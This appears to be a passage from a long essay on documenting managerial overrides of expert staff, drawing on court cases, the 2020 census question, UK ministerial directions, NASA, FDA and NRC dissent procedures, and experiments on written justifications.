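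The usual test comes from the case that followed, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court held that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and it had never explained why it didn't. Five of the nine justices also faulted its reasoning about the belts, because it had not addressed the fact that people have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic one keeps working until someone detaches it. The agency had cited uncertainty about how many people would use the belts. The majority replied that an agency facing uncertainty must still explain what the evidence does show and why that supports its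 choice.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four Supreme Court justices outside the majority, thought the agency's explanation about seat belts was adequate, though "by no means a model". The agency had expected a small increase in belt use and judged that it was not worth the cost. He added that a newly elected government may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently. On his reading, the agency was partly changing how it weighed costs and benefits, which required no new evidence. But the expected small increase was a forecast, and the majority was right to ask what it was based on.

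Changing a policy does not in itself require a stronger justification. The Federal Communications Commission had for years not penalised broadcasters for a single swear word, then decided that even one could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), five Supreme Court justices upheld the new policy and declined to require stricter review of every policy change. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and have good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove them better than the old reasons. In a passage reproduced in Ballotpedia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, Justice Scalia named exceptions. For example, an agency must give a more detailed justification when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones.

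That exception fits an override on the facts, where the manager has to address the evidence behind the staff's number. The parallel isn't exact because Fox concerned an agency contradicting its own findings, and a staff memo becomes the agency's finding only if the person in charge adopts it. Justice Breyer, dissenting, wanted the agency to explain why it had changed its mind as well as why the new policy was sensible. His standard seems better suited to an override record, since readers already have the staff's reasons and want to know what is wrong with them.

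### The citizenship question on the 2020 census

In December 2017 the US Department of Justice asked the Census Bureau to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The department said it needed the number of voting-age citizens in every census block to enforce the Voting Rights Act. A minority group that challenges a voting map under the act must usually show that its eligible voters could form a majority in a district. Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, had the authority to decide.

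John Abowd, the Census Bureau's chief scientist, sent Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross the staff's analysis on 19 January 2018. *Technical Review of the Department of Justice Request to Add Citizenship Question* (Abowd, 2018) estimated how many households would stop returning their census forms on their own if the question were added. Bureau staff compared how the same addresses had responded in 2010 to the short census form and to a longer survey that asked about citizenship. Households with and without noncitizens were both less likely to return the longer form, but the drop was 5.1 percentage points larger for households with at least one noncitizen. The Bureau expected 126 million households in 2020, 9.8% of them with a noncitizen. Applying the 5.1-point difference to that group gave an estimate of about 630,000 households that would stop responding on their own.

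Interviewers would have to follow up with those households, which would cost at least $27.5 million more. Follow-up interviews also produce more errors than forms that people return themselves. Abowd expected the census to count about 139,000 fewer people correctly, or 432,000 fewer if neighbours and other stand-ins had to answer for all of these households.

Ross could fairly have objected to the comparison because the longer survey asked dozens of other questions, and noncitizen households might have found those harder too, for example because of language. Abowd acknowledged many explanations for the lower response to longer forms, but thought it reasonable to infer that a citizenship question would reduce response further, especially in noncitizen households. His estimate was otherwise cautious. He assumed an average of three visits to each household, although he expected many to receive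 six, and he thought the gap in response would be wider in 2020 than in 2010.

Abowd compared three options, and Ross later asked about a fourth.

| Option | Extra cost | Block-level citizenship data | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Change nothing on the form | About $350,000 | As now, or improved by modelling | None |
| B. Ask everyone | At least $27.5m | Better than now, with serious problems | Less accurate |
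| C. Use existing government records | $0.5m to $2m | Best | None |
| D. Ask everyone and also use records | As B | Poorer than C | As B |

Abowd recommended A or C. Part of his case for C was that people often misreport their status. When government records showed that someone was not a citizen, about a third of survey responses said that they were. Ross's department sent back 35 questions, including whether such a small increase in follow-up visits was really a significant concern. The Bureau answered that it was, and explained why the extra households would be unusually expensive to count. *The Census Bureau's very costly question choice* (Federal Times, 2018) quotes Abowd's reply of 1 March that the fourth option would give poorer citizenship data than C and have all the drawbacks of B.

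The Bureau was less sure in a separate note comparing C and D. Under C, it would have no record for about 35 million people and would have to estimate their citizenship with a statistical model. Under D, it would need the model for only about 14 million, but would accept wrong answers from people who misreported their status. The Bureau admitted that it could not yet compare the size of these errors. Anyone who wanted to override the recommendation could cite the Bureau's own note in support.

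On 26 March the secretary chose option D. Ross (2018), in *Reinstatement of a Citizenship Question on the 2020 Decennial Census Questionnaire*, gave the Justice Department's request as his reason. WFDD's *2020 Census Will Ask About Respondents' Citizenship Status* quotes his argument that the question would not lower the response rate of people who had already decided not to respond. That is true, but the Bureau was worried about people who would return a form without the question and might not return one with it. His better argument was that the effect on response was hard to assess and that complete citizenship data was worth the risk. He therefore overrode the Bureau partly on the facts and partly on how to weigh the risk against the value of the data.

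The Department of Commerce (2018) announced that the Secretary had made his decision after a comprehensive review led by the Census Bureau. A reader who knew nothing else could easily have assumed that the Bureau agreed with him.

### A reasonable choice with a false reason

Several groups sued, and in June 2019 the Supreme Court issued two rulings on Ross's reasoning. *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019) lists which justices joined each.

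In the first, Chief Justice Roberts and four conservative colleagues held that Ross could weigh the evidence as he had and did not have to accept the Bureau's inferences. They reasoned that both C and D involved trade-offs between accuracy and completeness, that the evidence did not point to a single reasonable choice, and that choosing between reasonable policies was the secretary's job. Justice Breyer and three others disagreed because they thought the evidence showed that the question would make the count less accurate without producing better citizenship data.

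In the second ruling, Roberts joined those four to hold that the Voting Rights Act was not the real reason. Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, some nine months before the Justice Department's request, and nothing suggested that he was then thinking about the act. His department had worked hard to obtain the request, and had tried other agencies first. The Justice Department also declined the Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting its stated need, which was odd if it wanted the data.

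Roberts was the only justice in both majorities. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) summed up the result by calling Ross's rationale reasonable, reasonably explained and contrived. The Court sent the decision back so that Ross could give his real reason. It did not rule out a citizenship question, but the deadline for printing the forms was close. On 2 July the Justice Department announced that the census would not include the question. Nine days later President Trump ordered agencies to give the Commerce Department their citizenship records, which was close to option C, the one Abowd had recommended.

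Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision as pretextual. He argued that officials often have several reasons for a decision, and that the evidence showed at most that leaders in both departments wanted the citizenship question for a variety of reasons. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Justice Alito's blunter objection that courts have no authority to ask whether a secretary's stated reasons were his real ones. Roberts agreed in part, writing that a court may not set aside a decision merely because politics or unstated reasons might also have influenced it.

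Thomas is right that few decisions have a single motive, and an override record that had to list them all would be unusable. But giving a false main reason does practical damage as well as being dishonest. Abowd's staff judged the options by how well they met the Justice Department's stated need. If Ross wanted the question for some other purpose, they were judging the options against the wrong need and could not look for a cheaper way to achieve what he wanted. The first ruling has the same problem, because it establishes that a reasonable secretary could have chosen D for the sake of the Voting Rights Act, but the second ruling found that Ross had not chosen it for that reason. Because Ross never recorded the actual benefit he sought, nobody outside his circle could weigh it against 630,000 households.

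### What the courts leave untested

A judge can find an agency's reasons coherent and honest without finding them correct. Bolinder describes the usual rule as being that courts should not block a decision that seems unwise if the agency has explained it and connected it rationally to the law's purpose. Judges don't often test whether the reasons are honest, either. They normally accept the agency's stated reason and look for evidence outside its official file only after a strong showing of bad faith.

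Neither census ruling settled whether the Bureau was right about response rates. By then, WRAL reported, government experts were predicting an undercount of about 6.5 million people. That summer the Bureau sent test forms to about 480,000 households, some with the citizenship question and some without. It found no significant difference in overall response, though response fell slightly in some areas with many noncitizens. Abowd's memo had implied an overall drop of only about half a percentage point, so the test is weak evidence against him. The prediction of 6.5 million looks more doubtful, although people might answer a test form more readily than a real census. Ross may have been closer to the truth about the risk than his critics thought, but the Court could not have relied on the test results in June because the Bureau did not have them yet.

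### Three weak sentences rewritten

The four cases suggest questions that a reviewer can ask about any stated reason:

- Did the owner hold this reason when she decided, or did someone supply it later?
- Does it lead from the evidence to this choice, and explain why she passed over the obvious alternative?
- If it contradicts the staff on a fact, does it deal with their evidence?
- Would she have decided differently if the reason had turned out to be false?

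Stock phrases in official memos usually fail at least one of these. The examples below come from three versions of the pump decision, in which a failure would cost 200 and the engineers valued the benefit at 15.

"On balance the benefits outweigh the risks" would fit any decision to go ahead. The manager could write this:

> I accept the engineers' 10% and their figure for the loss. They valued the benefit at 15 because they counted only our savings on repairs. The old pump also floods about 30 homes each winter, and I value preventing that at another 10. The same households would bear most of the loss if the new pump failed.

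The expected loss is still 20, and the benefit is now 25. A reader can dispute the extra 10, or ask the 30 households whether they would take the risk.

"The estimate is overly conservative" is a claim about facts with no facts in it. A better version would be:

> I accept the engineers' 5% for a mild winter but not their 30% for a hard one, since they have no test below −5°C. Last winter another utility ran 60 of these pumps at −10°C, and two failed. I use 5% for hard winters as well, which lowers the overall chance from 10% to 5%.

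If the engineers' 30% estimate were right, about 18 of the other utility's 60 pumps should have failed, but it reported two. Anyone can call the utility to check that number and ask whether it installed the pumps in the same way.

The third sentence is "There is substantial uncertainty about the risk, so we should not delay." Uncertainty is usually a reason to find out more, and the road safety agency lost its case partly because it offered little else. Here the manager has to explain why she won't wait:

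> Nobody knows how the seals behave below −5°C, and a cold test would take six weeks. I will test one pump and install another now, without waiting for the results, because the contractor leaves on 30 March and cannot return until January, when the old pumps will be flooding the street again.

A reviewer can check the contractor's dates and ask whether another firm was free in May. The reviewer can also ask the manager whether she would have waited if the contractor had offered to come back in May. If the manager says no, the contractor's availability was not her reason for not waiting.

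## Who signs, who is told, and how objecting staff are heard

The manager's record for the water pump names its owner and includes the engineers' reply, but if it stays in her files, nobody can hold her to it. Someone who wasn't involved in the decision has to receive it, and engineers who still object need a way to take their case past her. British ministries, NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have quite different rules for this.

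| | What starts it | Who decides and signs | Who is told | What the public sees | The objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministerial direction | The ministry's top official finds that a plan fails a spending standard | The minister | The state auditor, the Treasury and two committees of Parliament | Both letters, unless secrecy is needed | Carries out the order, and the minister answers for it |
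| NASA formal dissent | A member of staff asks for a higher-level review | The next manager up, and finally the head of NASA | The managers in that chain | Nothing automatically | Gets a decision and can appeal |
| FDA scientific dispute | A reviewer appeals against a centre's decision | The commissioner | The people in the dispute | The memos, in the best-known case | Gets a written ruling |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission differing professional opinion | An employee objects in writing to an agency position | An office director, after a panel reports | The panel and senior managers | A summary, and the full file if the objector asks and the agency clears it | Gets a written decision and can appeal |

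### British ministers and the written direction

The most senior official in a British ministry is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires this official to check major plans against four standards. *Regularity* means that the spending has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury. *Propriety* means that it meets high standards of public conduct. To assess *value for money*, the official compares the plan with the alternatives, including doing nothing. *Feasibility* means that the ministry can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

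If a plan fails one of these, the official first tries to change it. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a written direction and states which standard the plan fails. Once the minister has signed, the official must carry out the order "without further ado" and promptly send the papers to the state auditor, the Treasury, the Public Accounts Committee and the committee that covers her ministry. The ministry then publishes both letters unless the public interest requires secrecy. A direction moves responsibility to the minister, but it can't make unlawful spending lawful.

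The official therefore doesn't have to win the argument or resign. The minister also can't avoid the record by not asking for advice, because the official starts the process. But a junior analyst can't start it and must first persuade the official that the plan fails.

In April 2022 the British government announced a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, whose government would process their claims. Ministers hoped this would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. The day before the announcement, Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, wrote to Priti Patel, the home secretary. In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)* (Rycroft, 2022), he accepted that the plan was regular, proper and feasible. But it would be value for money only if it deterred enough people, and he did not believe anyone could obtain sufficient evidence that it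 would. He added that the plan might still work, and that it was entirely appropriate for Patel to make that judgement.

Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*. She conceded that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start, but was confident that the plan offered the best chance of producing one. She cited Denmark, Greece and Australia as countries where deterrents had succeeded, and argued that without action, costs would rise and people would keep dying. She wrote that it would be imprudent to let the lack of modelling delay the policy.

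The letters make clear who decided and what Rycroft and Patel disagreed about, but they are much weaker on numbers. Rycroft had no estimate of deterrence for Patel to reject, and she offered none of her own. Neither letter gives the cost of the scheme or the number of people it would have to deter to pay for itself. Officials can calculate that number without predicting whether the scheme will succeed. The Home Office published a calculation of this kind in June 2023 for a later bill with the same aim. It estimated that relocating one person would cost about £169,000 and that the government would save about £106,000 in support for each person relocated or deterred. Each relocation would therefore cost a net £63,000, and the policy would break even if it deterred about 37% of those who would otherwise come (63 ÷ 169). If Patel had written that she expected the scheme to deter more than a break-even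 share like this, readers could have checked her expectation against the results.

In *What the Home Secretary's Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2022) writes that a direction means the official was concerned enough to want the minister to take responsibility for the decision. He cautions that it does not by itself mean the proposal is wrong, unworkable or unlawful.

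Legal challenges stalled the scheme, and a new government scrapped it in 2024. BBC News' *Tories spent £700m on Rwanda scheme, Cooper says* quotes Yvette Cooper, the new home secretary, as saying that it had cost £700m and sent four volunteers to Rwanda. Her predecessor accused her of using made-up numbers, but the East Anglian Daily Times reported a later breakdown that came to £715m. Cooper also told Parliament that 84,000 people had crossed the Channel between the signing of the deal and its end, according to The Independent. Since the government never forcibly removed anyone to Rwanda, these figures can't show what effect regular removals would have had. They give more reason to doubt Rycroft's finding that the plan was feasible, which neither he nor Patel had questioned.

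The direction also did little to keep Parliament informed about the money. In December 2023, Rycroft disclosed in *Matthew Rycroft letter to PAC and HASC* (2023) that the Home Office had paid Rwanda £100m that April, and wrote that the 2022 direction covered it. On 8 December the chairs of two committees complained to the state auditor that Parliament lacked information about the spending. The National Audit Office's *The costs of the UK-Rwanda Partnership* found that the Home Office had by then paid £220m into a development fund for Rwanda, plus a £20m advance for people who had not arrived. The auditors reached no conclusion on value for money, because that depended on the scheme's deterrent effect, for which Rycroft had lacked evidence in 2022. Under the Treasury's current rules, officials should consider whether an old direction still covers a scheme that has changed or grown, and ask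 the minister at suitable stages whether she still supports it. Stating a price in the original letters would have made these checks easier. The UK avoided a larger bill in 2026, when arbitrators rejected a claim by Rwanda for more than £100m, with one judge dissenting on part of it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain not liable for £100 million Rwanda payment* (2026).

Some directions involve no real disagreement. In February 2026 the head of the civil service was leaving at short notice, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted to give him more than his contract required. Little (2026), in *Letter from Cat Little CB*, could not conclude whether the payment was value for money. By precedent, the prime minister also decides such payments, because senior officials have a conflict of interest over their own boss. She suggested he could consider the public interest in closing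 the matter and avoiding distraction for the government. Starmer (2026), in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, repeated these two points, said he was satisfied and told her to proceed. Neither letter gives the amount. When an official supplies the minister's reasons as well as her own doubts, readers can learn very little from his reply about what he thought.

The number of ministerial directions is a poor measure of overrides. The Institute for Government (2021) counted 19 in 2020, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade, but the pandemic forced ministries to spend before anyone could assess the plans properly. The institute adds that ministers who receive a warning normally choose another option, and the count leaves out those cases.

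### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Among other things, investigators criticised how NASA managers had handled engineers' worries about the damage. NASA's rules for spaceflight programmes now let staff agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the objector and the manager together write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then take the document to the next level of management. The objector can appeal as far as the Administrator, who runs NASA, and the documents stay on file.

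The best-known dissent after Columbia concerned the shuttle Discovery's July 2006 flight (STS-121). Foam ramps covered 34 brackets on the fuel tank to stop ice from forming, and pieces of the foam could break off. According to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006), NASA's risk chart listed the ramps as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that they would probably cause catastrophic damage over the life of the programme if nobody redesigned them. Spaceflight Now reported that no shuttle had previously flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk. A replacement was not ready. In a wind-tunnel test, a large chunk of the new design blew off, while the old one shed only a little foam (Spaceflight Now). Wayne Hale, the programme manager, put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the risk was too great for him to accept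 alone, which sent the decision to the agency's leaders.

Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both voted "no-go" at the review in June. The certificate they had to sign contained a printed sentence agreeing to the launch, so each man crossed it out and handwrote his own. Scolese wrote that he remained no-go because the shuttle might be lost, but would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station. O'Connor's note was similar. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) published, they still said the agency should redesign the ramps before flying, but believed the crew could return safely. They later told reporters that a rescue shuttle could collect the astronauts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

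NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes another objector, a propulsion group from three NASA centres that called the risk unacceptable. But William Gerstenmaier, who polled the review board, insisted that the engineers had been divided and that the dispute had not pitted all the engineers against all the managers.

Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch. SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006) records the reasons he gave at a press briefing two weeks before the planned date. He did not believe that losing a vehicle to the ramps was "probable" over the 16 flights he expected to remain, because the shuttle had flown 114 times with them without such a loss. He also weighed the risk differently, because he did not think foam damage would kill the crew, though it might destroy a shuttle and end the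 programme, and he wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010.

Griffin's factual argument depends on what "probable" means, which he declined to specify. If it means an even chance of losing a shuttle to the ramps over 16 flights, or about 4.2% per flight, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss would be less than 1%, and Griffin would have been right to reject the label. If it means a 10% chance over 16 flights, or about 0.66% per flight, 114 flights would pass without a loss nearly half the time. The flight record was therefore strong evidence against a 4.2% risk per flight but almost no evidence against a 0.66% risk. Discovery's tank also differed from the earlier ones, because NASA had removed another set of foam ramps after the previous flight. Griffin admitted that NASA's models predicted worse damage than the flights had shown, and that nobody fully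 understood why.

His other reason was much better. He separated the risk to the shuttle from the risk to the crew, explained why he would accept the first, and named the safeguards he was relying on. He added that he would have had to think harder about launching without those safeguards, so anyone planning a flight that could not reach the space station would know that his reasoning did not apply. But he was too vague about how long to keep flying the old ramps, saying only "a few times" until NASA had a better design. The first tank with the full set of redesigned parts flew in 2008, after several more missions.

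Discovery returned safely. O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011, and Scolese became NASA's acting Administrator in 2009, so objecting publicly evidently did not ruin either career. Unlike the Thiokol engineers before Challenger, both men knew their objections had reached the person making the decision.

In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home from the space station without its two astronauts, after thruster failures and helium leaks, although Boeing thought it could carry them safely. Starliner landed without trouble in September, but that doesn't show NASA was wrong to be careful. That December, by contrast, NASA decided that its next Orion capsule could carry a crew with the same heat shield design that had lost chunks of charred material on an uncrewed flight in 2022. It planned a different path through the atmosphere to reduce the damage. Charles Camarda,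 a former astronaut and NASA engineer, objected publicly. Formal dissent is for people who work on a programme, and a retired expert has no similar right to a written answer.

### Two drugs that FDA managers approved over their reviewers

In 2016 the FDA had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This fatal disease mostly affects boys, whose muscles waste away because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. The manufacturer, Sarepta, relied mainly on a trial with 12 boys, and the agency's reviewers were not convinced that the drug had helped them. US law also allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In muscle samples from another 12 patients, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%.

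Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, thought this increase was too small to make a benefit likely. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, accepted the measurement but judged that even a small increase might help. She also judged that the law allowed flexibility for rare, fatal diseases. On 14 July she signed her decision to approve the drug, and Unger appealed four days later.

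An appeal at this level is mainly about whether the centre followed its own procedures and gave the objector a hearing. The chief scientist reports on the dispute, and the commissioner rules. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, went further and sided with the reviewers on the science. She also recorded Woodcock's worry that Sarepta might not be able to pay for further research if the FDA rejected the drug. Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement in September. The FDA then approved the drug and published the memos by Unger, Woodcock, Borio and Califf.

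Few overrides have a better public record. It shows that both sides accepted the same measurement but disagreed about what it predicted and how sure the agency had to be. It also shows a concern about the company's finances that was unrelated to whether the drug worked. But Unger wanted a ruling on what the evidence showed, and Califf mostly decided who should judge it.

The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit, and Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for its results. In November 2025 the company reported that a trial of two similar drugs, which the FDA had also approved because they raised dystrophin, had missed its main goal. This result supports Unger's doubts, though the trial did not test eteplirsen.

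A second case involved the same company and disease. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, overrode his reviewers twice on a treatment called Elevidys. In June 2023 he approved it for children aged four and five who could walk. That autumn a larger trial missed its main goal of improving children's scores on a set of movement tests. Marks pointed to better results on other measures, such as how quickly the children could get up from the floor. In June 2024 he extended the approval to all patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk, although the trial had included only children aged four to seven who could walk.

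In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. That November the FDA limited the treatment to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. The evidence so far is strongest against Marks's decision to include patients who cannot walk, which went furthest beyond the trial, and is less clear for younger children. Sarepta has cited longer follow-up in which treated children did better than untreated children from other studies, but the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the treatment.

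### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

Since 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let employees file differing professional opinions on positions it has already adopted. The employee explains in writing why the position is wrong and what could happen if it isn't changed. An office director then appoints a panel of three, including one member from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports, the director issues a written decision, and the employee can appeal to a more senior official. If a document is still in draft, an employee can instead refuse to agree to it and attach reasons, which the responsible manager must answer.

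Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a formal dissent, called a differing professional opinion, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand the shaking. The panel that reviewed his opinion disagreed, as did the official who decided his appeal in September 2014. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported on the opinion. Peck got a reasoned answer, but it took more than a year, and the plant kept operating in the meantime.

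Employees may suffer for objecting even when the procedure works. In an internal study that the commission released in 2018, some employees who had used these routes described retaliation, such as lower performance ratings or lost promotions. These are the employees' own accounts, and a manager might have had other reasons for a low rating. But such accounts may discourage other staff from objecting, whether or not they are accurate. Objections can also be hard to resolve before a deadline. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and an objection that takes a year to resolve would use up most of that time.

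### Publishing now or later

If an organisation publishes an override before acting on it, outsiders can find mistakes while there is still time to fix them. Griffin told reporters that he wanted to hear about any flaws in his logic, and they had two weeks to look for them. The FDA published the eteplirsen memos only when it approved the drug, and by then the decision was final. It had reasons to wait, since an early leak could have moved Sarepta's share price or revealed commercial secrets.

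Some overrides have to stay secret for longer. In Britain the official must still send the papers to the auditor, the Treasury and the two committees, and explain when she expects to publish them. The public can't check how often this happens. The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, shows no directions published between 2011 and 2014, so ministers may have given none, or given some in secret. In *Ministerial Powers*, Murray (2026) was asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, and replied for the Treasury that such information is not published. A yearly count would reveal very little about any single direction.

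Even private notice to an auditor can fail. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence discovered that a spreadsheet naming Afghans who had applied to resettle in Britain had leaked, and it obtained a court order that barred anyone from reporting even that the order existed. The government then set up a secret resettlement scheme. According to HM Treasury's *Sharing information covered by injunctions* (2026), neither the chair of the Public Accounts Committee nor the state auditor learned of the scheme until a court lifted the order in July 2025. The committee said, in an account carried by Wired-Gov, that the ministry had told one director at the audit office that there was a secret matter, gave no details of its cost or scale, and forbade the director to tell anyone else there. The Treasury's new guidance requires officials to tell ministers, before they seek such an order, whether the auditor needs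 the information. An official who wants to withhold it must write down why and for how long.

An organisation that needs secrecy could follow the same approach. It can delay publication until a stated date, but at least one person who was not involved in the decision should see the full record straight away and have permission to act on it.

### Naming the objectors or shielding them

Naming the person who made an objection helps readers judge it and lets them ask that person questions, but it also carries risks. *Complexity and Courage in US Federal Executive Decisionmaking*, by Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, cites a laboratory study in which superiors gave lower ratings to subordinates who presented correct information that contradicted the leader. It also cites an experiment in which Navy crews were less likely to accept a correct answer from a junior member than from a senior one. Putting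 a junior engineer's name on an objection may therefore harm her career and make readers less likely to accept the objection.

Rycroft, O'Connor and Scolese had less to fear because objecting was part of their jobs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a way to protect people whose jobs don't give them that role. In a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, technical staff who object on safety grounds would have a surrogate argue for them, so that they could stay anonymous. She wants the process to resolve objections, not just report them. Unlike an anonymous note, a surrogate can answer questions, but in a team of five everyone may still guess who objected.

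A sensible rule would name the decision owner and any senior official whose job includes objecting, and let everyone else choose between signing and using a surrogate. The person in charge can also make it easier to speak up. In another experiment that Kelman and colleagues describe, only one member of each group knew the right answer. When the leader actively encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of groups answered correctly, versus 36% when the leader did not. That suggests asking each person in turn, since people can easily stay silent when asked as a group whether anyone disagrees, as happened on the Challenger call.

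### A veto or a right to an answer

None of the objectors in these cases could stop the decision. Griffin told reporters that "advisors advise" and that the Administrator has to decide. The argument for giving objectors a veto is that a right to an answer won't stop a manager who has already made up her mind, and that she may gain more from going ahead than the people who would bear the loss.

A veto creates the opposite problem, because people blame a safety chief for accidents but rarely for benefits that never arrived. In the running example, where the benefit is 15 and the possible loss is 200, going ahead is worthwhile if the chance of loss is below 7.5%. A safety chief who wants to avoid blame might veto anything above 1%. If the chance of loss were 2%, each veto would lose an average gain of 11 (the benefit of 15 minus an expected loss of 4). The safety chief would also become the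 real decision owner without having to explain what the organisation gave up. A manager who wanted to go ahead would then have more reason to press him for a lower estimate or to appoint someone more agreeable.

Narrow vetoes are easier to defend. British ministries can't go ahead without the Treasury's consent where legislation requires it, even if the minister has signed a direction. NASA's rules require formal consent from the people who will risk their own lives, or from someone who speaks for them. This protects astronauts better than an engineer's general veto would, because the astronauts can weigh the purpose of the flight against their own safety. Their consent protects them only if they get an honest estimate, and the rule does nothing for people who never agreed to take part, such as those living near a nuclear plant.

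For most decisions, giving objecting staff a right to an answer and a right to move the decision up one level seems better than giving them a veto. Hale used something like it when he passed the foam risk to Griffin. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to do the same, the officials who approved the Challenger launch would have known about the 53°F limit. Moving a decision up doesn't guarantee a better one, as Peck would probably agree, but it prevents a manager from quietly dismissing an objection to her own plan.

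The argument also has to end at some point, and a study by Kelman and colleagues gives a fair reason to limit the right of reply to one round. They interviewed 20 heads of US government agencies, ten of whom experts had nominated as outstanding. All ten described their hardest decision as one that mainly took courage, not one complicated by the information involved. The researchers suggest that more conflicting advice can be counterproductive in such cases. However, these are leaders' own accounts, and a stubborn manager could describe a bad override in the same way.

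The water pump manager could set limits on objections in advance. If she plans to sign on 10 March, engineers who object in writing by 6 March get a written answer before she signs. They can then ask her superior to decide by 12 March, while the order is on hold. Later objections go on file, and she has to answer them at the review. If one reveals a new danger, she should instead stop the work and ask for a new estimate.

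## Whether written reasons improve decisions, and how to review past overrides

Before the pump manager signs, she writes a record, her engineers write a reply, and her superior may rule on their objections. This work is easier to defend if it also improves decisions. The closest experiments are on people who adjust sales forecasts, who also start with an estimate they did not make and choose whether to depart from it.

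### What changes when people must give a reason

Goodwin (2000) gave people statistical forecasts for a series that foreseeable special events sometimes disturbed, and tested three small changes to the procedure. Accuracy improved when the forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it. It also improved when anyone who changed the forecast had to record a reason. Asking people for the size of their adjustment instead of a new forecast worked less well. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, add that having to give a reason cut unnecessary adjustments without discouraging useful ones.

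The result is about as good as a rule like this could produce, but it doesn't prove that writing made anyone think harder. Keyes, in *The impact of judgment on statistical forecasts*, summarises Goodwin's three explanations, which are that people no longer felt their bosses expected a change, that accepting the forecast was less work than explaining a departure from it, and that the procedure made them look at the forecast more carefully. Only the last involves better thinking. People who had to ask for a change but not explain it also became more accurate, so some of the benefit probably came from making the forecast the default.

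Other obstacles can stop good changes as well as bad ones. In the 2011 experiment, each participant forecast demand for one product over 41 months. In nine of those months, a sales promotion raised demand, but the statistical forecast did not account for it. For one group, the software blocked small adjustments. These participants made fewer unnecessary changes, but they also made fewer useful ones and sometimes adjusted by far too much, so their accuracy suffered. Another group received advice on when to adjust and often ignored it. Requiring a reason is better than a ban because people with a good reason can still make the change.

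A randomised trial in 47 American primary care practices, published by Daniella Meeker and colleagues in 2016, provides stronger evidence from ordinary work. In some of the practices, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for a cough or cold that it could not help had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in these practices fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because their doctors knew about the study. The researchers therefore attributed a drop of about seven percentage points to the typed reasons.

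The improvement faded once the requirement ended. A year later, doctors who had been required to type reasons were prescribing inappropriately at 10.2% of visits, compared with 11.8% in the control group. They had apparently not formed a lasting habit of checking themselves, and they prescribed more once no colleague would read their notes.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no benefit from asking people to explain their estimates. In the first experiment, 144 people in Berlin estimated how toxic imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and learned the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of these estimates, chosen at random, well enough for a stranger to reproduce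 them. In a later test, this group's typical error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who had explained nothing. The researchers calculated that data like these were between five and six times as likely if explaining made no difference as if it did. A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule for toxicity, gave a similar result. The only clear effect was that people felt less confident about an estimate they had just explained.

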